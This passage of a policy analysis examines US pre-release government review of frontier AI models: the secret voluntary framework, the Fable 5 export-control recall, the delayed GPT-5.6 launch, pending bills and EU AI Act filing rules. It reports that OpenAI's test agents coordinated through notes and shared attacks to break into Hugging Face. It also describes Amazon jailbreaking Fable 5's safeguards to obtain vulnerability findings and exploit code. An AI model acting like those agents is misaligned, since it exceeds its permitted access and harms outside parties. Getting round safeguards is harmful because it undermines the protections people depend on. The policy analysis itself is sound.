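- **Trusted partners.** De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 in early August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.
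- **Foreign governments.** It was unclear whether any of them could qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond when Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* asked.
- **Participation and results.** Neither the administration nor a company has to reveal that a review took place or what it found, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman's public confirmation of the Astra review, which he called "productive", was his own choice.

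The largest gap concerns what happens after a bad result. Suppose the reviewers find in the third week that a model can take over well-defended networks. The order does not require the developer to respond or the reviewers to put their findings in writing. They could ask for stronger safeguards, a shorter list of partners or a later launch, and the developer could refuse, at least on paper. De Mooy proposes that every review should end in one of five decisions:

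- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

Each decision would come with written reasons. A list like this would help companies plan and make it harder for officials to turn a request into an order without anyone noticing.

Axios found that the framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release. One such incident had occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Nolan relays an account of a talk in which OpenAI's researchers traced the breach to early May. Agents testing an unreleased model had struggled with their tasks and begun leaving notes for one another, and they later shared partly working attacks. Early access to nearly final models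 would not reliably catch a problem that starts during internal testing.

Congress has not passed a law that defines an incident or specifies who should investigate one. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new group Trump set up to coordinate federal AI policy, told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This addresses part of the gap, but a report to the government does not inform the public.

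CAISI's position also remained unclear. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It may well take part in the reviews, but no public document assigns it that job.

### The case for secrecy, and the lawsuit

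The administration has said little about why it is withholding the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios raised this in August, a White House official replied that officials would not "broadcast" documents just because they were unclassified. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the White House did not answer when asked for its reasons. Officials had told companies that they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework. The White House's more substantial argument, reported by TechRadar, is that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret.

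That argument is strong for the benchmark. An adversary that knew the tasks and the threshold could learn what American testers look for, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. The argument is much weaker for the procedure, because a hostile government would gain almost nothing from knowing which office a developer should call, how long a review can last or whether a company can appeal.

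The non-profit Protect Democracy tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) went to the agencies on 7 August and asked for the complete framework. The requests also covered GOLD EAGLE, the order's clearinghouse for software flaws. On 1 September, Protect Democracy (2026) asked a court to order the agencies to process its requests faster. Two weeks later, the group narrowed its demands to four kinds of record, including the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners and the legal basis for the arrangement.

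The government refused on 30 October. It withheld all 60 pages of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The index of withheld records lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

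The government relied on three exemptions for the framework. Exemption 1 protects classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects privileged records such as internal deliberations. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Parts of it may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified it later. Exemption 5 also seems hard to apply to a finished text that officials had already shown to outside companies. A judge might accept either claim after seeing the document, but the public index is too brief for outsiders to assess them.

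No publication or amendment of the framework, and no official list of participants, had come to light by early December 2026. The administration's later announcements mostly concerned a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the signatories agreed on dates for some of these commitments on 3 December. The companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year, and board committees would aim to meet by 31 January 2027. None of the reported dates concerns government access to unreleased models, so the accord does not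 replace the framework.

### Why open models are outside

Anyone can download the weights of an open model and run it on their own computers. The framework excludes these models and states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after their release, according to Axios. The administration has not publicly explained the exclusion.

Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, offered one explanation in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. He said the framework is a way for developers to cooperate before a release, and was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A source familiar with the discussions added that it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese companies do not care about. This is a good reason not to expect submissions from Chinese companies, but it does not explain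 why an American company that plans to publish its weights should be left out, since it could cooperate as easily as OpenAI.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration is "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". On this view, officials want open models to succeed because they keep a few large companies from controlling the market. Nvidia took part in the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports open models and had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in Washington the week before. No public evidence shows that he influenced the exclusion.

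For security, early access matters at least as much for open models as for closed ones, because the weeks before an open model's release are the best chance to act on a finding. If officials discover a dangerous capability in a closed model after launch, the developer can tighten its filters or take the model offline. The developer of an open model can do neither for copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

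The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an official advisory against using them. These would affect who uses the models in the United States, but American defenders would still not learn in advance what the models can do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, warned that the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies.

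### Objections from smaller developers and researchers

Smaller companies' main complaint is that they do not know the rules. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left them and open-source companies out of the talks. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that had not been briefed might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. That would defeat part of the framework's purpose, because a small company that unexpectedly builds a model with strong cyber capabilities is the least likely to have government contacts already.

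According to Nolan, they also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved" to open models that no official has reviewed. De Mooy likewise expects that companies could advertise having completed the review. However, some companies may benefit from being left out, because they avoid a month of scrutiny while trying to catch up with the leaders. Which effect is larger depends on the buyers. A bank or a hospital might pay more for a reviewed model, while a start-up that wants a cheap model to adapt probably would not care.

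On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and its signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They added that Congress needs the text while it works on AI legislation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that several senators had already written to the administration with questions, and argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) also called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and noted in October that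 its coverage was still unclear.

De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but asks for the procedures that normally come with one. She points out that export-control rules have for decades included published technical limits, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same by publishing the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review, or a rough computing-power threshold like the one in the Biden order. She concedes that later training can change what a model does without using much more computing power, but with a threshold, a developer would at least know in advance whether to expect a review.

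She also wants the review to have a fixed maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a legal power and states its reasons. Developers formally have that freedom already, because the framework is voluntary. A published rule would make the freedom easier to use, since a company could launch on day 31 without seeming to defy the government. Officials would also have to decide quickly whether a finding was serious enough to justify formal action. Developers could appeal to a different authority, and the public would get yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, the length of the reviews and their outcomes.

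De Mooy also objects that a benchmark usually tests one model, while some dangers come from many AI agents that share information and tools. This criticism would apply even if the White House published everything. The Hugging Face breach fits her description, since the agents passed partial exploits and tasks to one another. A model could score below the NSA's threshold on its own and still be dangerous in such a group. Testers could partly address this by running many copies together, but they would need to know how the developer and its customers plan to use the model.

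Some critics object to the choice of the NSA. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian-led body in charge of oversight, argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The NSA has expertise in cyber attack that few civilian agencies can match, which is a good reason to let it run the benchmark. But it also has an interest in the result, because a model that finds software flaws could add to the exploits that agencies stockpile. Under the order, the NSA director is responsible for both the benchmark and the final decision. A civilian office could instead make that decision, using the NSA's score as one piece of evidence.

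## When a government asks a developer to delay or limit a release

In June 2026, while officials were still writing the voluntary framework, the US government restricted two new releases. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies because the White House had asked it to limit the launch. Only the order to Anthropic was legally binding, but many observers concluded that American developers now needed permission to launch their strongest models.

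### Eighteen days of export controls

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and sold it to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the planned launch date several times and that nobody objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. It does not break that total down, so the US government's share could have been small.

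| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls officials about a way past Fable 5's safeguards; at least five other companies call that evening or the next morning |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source |
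| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public |

Most of the detail about 11 and 12 June comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios, and each side had reasons to make the other look stubborn. Both sides agree that the government made a request before it issued an order.

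In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only way to comply immediately was to block Americans too.

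### What the government objected to

Because Lutnick gave no reasons, outsiders have had to infer the government's objection from later statements. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's position that the jailbreak exposed a few minor flaws that were already known.

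Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

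These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves. They are weaker evidence that the method is not dangerous, because a prompt that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models, but its post does not describe trying it on harder targets.

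Part of the disagreement may come from how Fable 5's safeguards work. Anthropic set the model's classifiers to block dangerous requests and, as what it calls a safety margin, many requests that were probably harmless. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore reach only the harmless requests in that margin, and Anthropic says this is what Amazon's method did. An official who heard only that someone had bypassed the safeguards could reasonably have assumed something much worse. A briefing before launch should explain which blocked requests are dangerous and which are blocked as a precaution.

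Neither side had an agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

Amazon's method would probably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models did just as well. It might score higher on ease of discovery, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Officials would still have to decide how much weight to give each score.

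### How the controls ended

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and cited progress in the daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Organisations named in an annex no longer needed a licence, even for their foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order had barred these staff from using the model for two weeks, although some of them might have helped to fix the problem.

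The letter of 26 June left the controls on Fable 5 in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick also wrote in it that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. The word "releases" could mean anything from advance notice to a promise to wait for consent. Four days later, Anthropic published its own list of commitments, which promised designated agencies expanded early access to models and safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, but did not include a promise to wait for approval.

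Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but stops more harmless coding requests. The company reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate on 12 June. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

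Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the remaining controls, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means an item reaches someone who should not have it. Yet it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and the company restored the model to users worldwide. This suggests officials were mainly worried about the jailbreak and used a rule about foreigners because it was available.

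### The GPT-5.6 preview

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic switched off its models. ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked the company to limit the launch. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

- **24 June.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told staff the same day that the company would begin with a limited preview.
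- **25 June.** Altman explained the plan in a memo and said he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.
- **26 June.** The preview began.
- **7 July.** A source confirmed that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI announced the date of the public launch.
- **9 July.** OpenAI released the model to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

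Altman wrote on 26 June, the day the preview began, that OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day. The public launch was therefore delayed by 13 days. The Center for American Progress reproduces his post, which began "Bad news".

Officials could probably refuse a customer early access to the model. The best evidence is Altman's memo to staff, which included the words "approving access customer by customer," according to The Information. He had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees. OpenAI presumably proposed the names, since it knew who wanted the model. It is not public whether officials turned anyone down.

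The government's consent to the public launch was also conditional. OpenAI said when the preview began that officials supported its plans for a wider release unless the extra testing raised concerns, according to Axios. Altman later told CNBC that the company had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported his claim that OpenAI made many changes during the talks. Without knowing what the changes were, outsiders cannot judge whether the 13 days led to better safeguards or mostly gave officials time to agree among themselves.

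### What export controls cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict exports of civilian technology with military uses. They apply to goods such as chips and to intangible items such as source code and technical data. The bureau can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule.

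BIS has used such letters before, including for Nvidia's exports to China, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Anthropic's letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. Representative Sam Liccardo questioned the department about the order in a letter of 18 June, calling it a significant new application of export-control powers to advanced AI (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

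Under US law, a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The release is treated as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a company in San Francisco gives a controlled program's source code to a French engineer on a temporary visa, it has made a deemed export to France and may need a licence. The company would not need one if the engineer were a permanent resident of the United States.

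The difficulty is deciding what a chatbot's user receives. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

| What the government controls | Whom this would affect | How well the law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign employees with access to them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
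| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive information needed to develop or use controlled cyber tools | Arguably, if an answer counts as controlled "technology" |
| Any use of the model over the internet | All foreign users | Poorly, because export rules have not traditionally covered foreign access to online software |

Lutnick's order covered any use of the models, which is where its legal basis is weakest. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the fullest analysis of the published text, finds that authority less plausible.

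One rule that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses and users linked to a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order also applied to people with no such link, such as a Canadian nurse. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Lutnick also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That law fits the government's concerns better, but the government would still have to show that giving someone access to a model is an export.

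A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the underlying technology. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this, so it could not easily dismiss the danger. But the regulations do not treat every way of obtaining a technology as a release. They exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Distillation is similar because a competitor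 has to do a great deal of work to extract something useful from the model's answers.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such use, but a bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what an older law means.

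Other legal powers fit no better. Trade sanctions can cover some cloud services, but the sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The department might have put the models on its list of controlled items, but it announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Biden-era rule that covered model weights. Some critics also object on constitutional free speech grounds. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* cites the argument that the order restrained expression in advance because of a speculative risk.

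The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. Even if the order was lawful, it did not match the stated danger. A ban on foreigners would not have stopped American criminals, who could have used Amazon's jailbreak just as easily. The order worked as a general recall because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. A company that checked passports could have kept the flawed model available to every American.

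### The authority behind the GPT-5.6 request

No legal order required OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the government has not publicly cited a law that would have let it issue one. Executive Order 14409 gave officials no such power, and OpenAI could not have been following the voluntary framework, which did not exist yet. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation.

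OpenAI still had reason to worry about refusing. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had made OpenAI's main rival withdraw a model within hours, and Lutnick took part in the discussions about both companies. He could have sent OpenAI a similar letter. OpenAI might have won in court, but a lawsuit would probably have taken much longer than the couple of weeks Altman expected to wait. A legally doubtful power can therefore be very effective when the government asks for a short delay.

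OpenAI had other reasons to agree. It wanted to influence the framework officials were writing, and it was already cooperating before the order against Anthropic. Nobody outside the company can tell which reason mattered most.

### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

People who call the arrangement de facto licensing mean that developers need consent in practice, whatever the law says. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made one of the earliest versions of this argument, though it objected mainly to the lack of rules. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, described the executive order as creating an involuntary system of preapproval. It added that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

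The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion. It concedes that no single government step amounted to a licensing regime, but argues that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. It is especially concerned about favouritism. A president could secretly give one political party early access to a model but not the other, or hold back a company's product while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, and the centre accepts that another administration might also have acted against Anthropic's models. But because the criteria are secret, outsiders could not easily detect such abuse.

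The administration bases its claim that the system is voluntary on the text of the executive order and the companies' cooperation. After the GPT-5.6 request, a source told Axios that the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and was not suddenly becoming more heavy-handed. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, described the return of Fable 5 as unprecedented cooperation between government and industry.

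Other statements by officials are harder to reconcile with a voluntary system, in which a company could launch a model without going through the administration or getting its approval. On 13 June Axios quoted an administration official as saying that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, because the government's own security had to be strong enough first. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

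The GPT-5.6 preview fits the definition of release approval in practice, since officials controlled who got the model and OpenAI waited for their consent before launching it publicly. Calling this a licensing system is a stronger claim, because a licence normally applies to everyone who meets known conditions. The evidence from June covers only two companies and one level of cyber capability. No developer is known to have refused a request made before release, so the penalty for refusing is unknown. Officials let Fable 5 launch and intervened three days later, which a licensing office would not normally do. GPT-6 Astra is also weak evidence for a general system, because OpenAI apparently made its own decision to delay the release.

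Some critics of the government's methods think it should have more power over releases. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. He wanted the tests to cover cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up those dangers. On the day of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Large companies can afford such a process more easily than small ones, so this position could be self-interested, but Anthropic took it before losing access to its own product and kept it afterwards.

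Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials lack both a trusted way to evaluate models and remedies proportionate to the problem. In the Fable 5 case, a proportionate remedy might have been to block the disputed kind of request for a few days while CAISI examined the method, leaving the model's other users unaffected. The R Street Institute is more doubtful about any intervention. It points out that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government can now shut down a model whenever somebody finds one.

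A shutdown can also reduce security. Security experts quoted by IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The Mythos 5 partners were using that model to find and repair flaws, and they lost it for two weeks because of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. The shutdown could have helped only if attackers could do something with Fable 5 that they could not do with other models, and Anthropic's tests suggest that other models could do what Amazon's examples showed.

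### What Congress could do instead

The American AI Security Act would replace informal requests with a mandatory review. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced it on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. In June, Gottheimer had welcomed Executive Order 14409 as a step in the right direction but complained that a purely voluntary process "lacks real teeth" (Rep. Gottheimer's office, *STATEMENT*, 2026).

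According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the Commerce Department write the regulations, in coordination with the NSA, the Defense Department and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether the model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so its review would cover more than the executive order's cyber benchmark.

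The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* also reported in September. A developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations, but could release it without them if the government missed its deadline.

Suppose the bill had been law and OpenAI had given the NSA access to GPT-5.6 on 27 May, around the time its briefings began. The first 30 days would have ended on 26 June, the planned launch date, and an extension would have run until 26 July. The NSA could have delayed the public release 17 days longer than the White House did. In exchange, OpenAI would have known from the start the latest date the delay could end, and officials would have had to make recommendations instead of relying on private pressure.

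Release by default gives the NSA a strong reason to finish on time. But if several companies submit models in the same month, an overworked agency could let a dangerous one through. Officials running late might instead issue a broad recommendation on the last day to avoid losing control. Much would depend on who decides whether a developer has followed a recommendation and how quickly the developer could challenge that decision.

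The bill would help less in a dispute like the one over Fable 5, where the government learned of the jailbreak only after launch. The NSA might have found it in a 30-day review, but no review will find every weakness. The requirement to submit modified models could even delay a fix. If regulators treated a new classifier as a substantial modification, the developer might have to wait up to 60 days before using it. The regulations would need an exception for urgent safety fixes.

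Another House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models that are already in use, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Its sponsors unveiled it in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill would give officials a clearer legal basis for an emergency shutdown than export control does. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary, with public disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

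Lawmakers have also proposed measures that rely more on transparency and standards. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the bill would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029. It would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government and bar states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. Cybersecurity Dive adds that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish risk frameworks and hire licensed outside auditors. CAISI would evaluate AI systems and license the auditors, so the government would learn more about models without having to approve each one.

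Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His argument is strongest for weapons, where an evaluator may need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer, and weaker for checking whether a company follows its own safety rules, which an auditor can do without a clearance.

The FRONTIER Act was waiting for a committee vote in late August. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face breach. The House referred Gottheimer's bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. By 17 November, Gottheimer was describing AI legislation as work for the next Congress. Bills not enacted before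 the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

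## What the law requires developers to file

No federal bill on frontier models has become law in the United States, and the duty to report test results to the Commerce Department ended when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. Developers still have to file documents with the European Commission and the state of California, and from 1 January 2027 with New York. China requires a filing before a chatbot can open to the public. Most of these documents are due on launch day or later, so an authority may get a thorough account of a dangerous capability too late to prepare for it.

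### Europe's early notice

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Obligations Under AI Act*, the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission is reviewing the figure. The revoked American order used a threshold ten times higher.

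Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. Developers can usually tell before training ends because they reserve computing power well in advance, according to Recital 112 in the copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A 100-day training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady pace would reach the 10²⁵ threshold at the end of the second day, so the notice would be due by day 16 even if the company had not foreseen meeting the threshold.

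The notice comes very early, but it has to show only that the model meets the threshold. It can't tell officials what the model will be able to do, because the developer doesn't know yet either. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate an unreported model as posing systemic risk.

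### The Model Report

Developers hand over the test results much later. *Article 55*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, obliges developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't set a date for handing over evaluation results. That date is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act.

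In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers are not on the list. A company that has not signed the code has to satisfy the Commission in some other way, and can expect more requests for information, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

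Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. Among much else, it contains:

- all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, with the tasks, the scoring and the methods for drawing out the model's abilities
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
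- the access and resources that the company's own testers and any outside testers had
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold

A company that followed these rules could not file a note as vague as the one in the invented example earlier. The random samples are especially useful because an official can read what the model did and judge whether the score is fair.

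The weakness is that a signatory only has to provide the report "by the time" it places the model on the market, so the AI Office may not see it until launch day. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime it must send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and any changes to the wider risk landscape, but not the full evaluation results. Officials could wait three weeks after reading the company's safety reasoning to see all the tests behind it.

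The filing deadline depends on when a developer places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A developer could therefore run a month-long preview for American partners alone without having to send the AI Office a Model Report.

In one forward-looking part of the report, the company must outline the techniques it intends to use over the next six months and how its future models may differ in what they can do. At Anthropic's recent pace, a report on one model could give the AI Office its first notice of the next two or three. But the code requires only a "high-level description", which a company could provide without saying anything that would help a cyber agency prepare.

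A company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when it is about to release a more capable model. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case that the model is safe, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the change. The company must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally.

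Incident reports are due sooner. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period begins when the company learns of the model's involvement. These duties apply throughout a model's life, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing, would appear to require a report within five days.

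### What the Commission can do with a filing

The Act does not require developers to wait for the Commission's answer before launching a model. But under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or reduce a risk that its own evaluation has found to be serious.

The *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, also lets the Commission act before a launch by ordering urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. Because a dangerous capability is not itself an infringement, officials would have to argue, for instance, that the company had not done enough to reduce the risk. They could hardly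 do that before the launch if the Model Report arrived the same morning.

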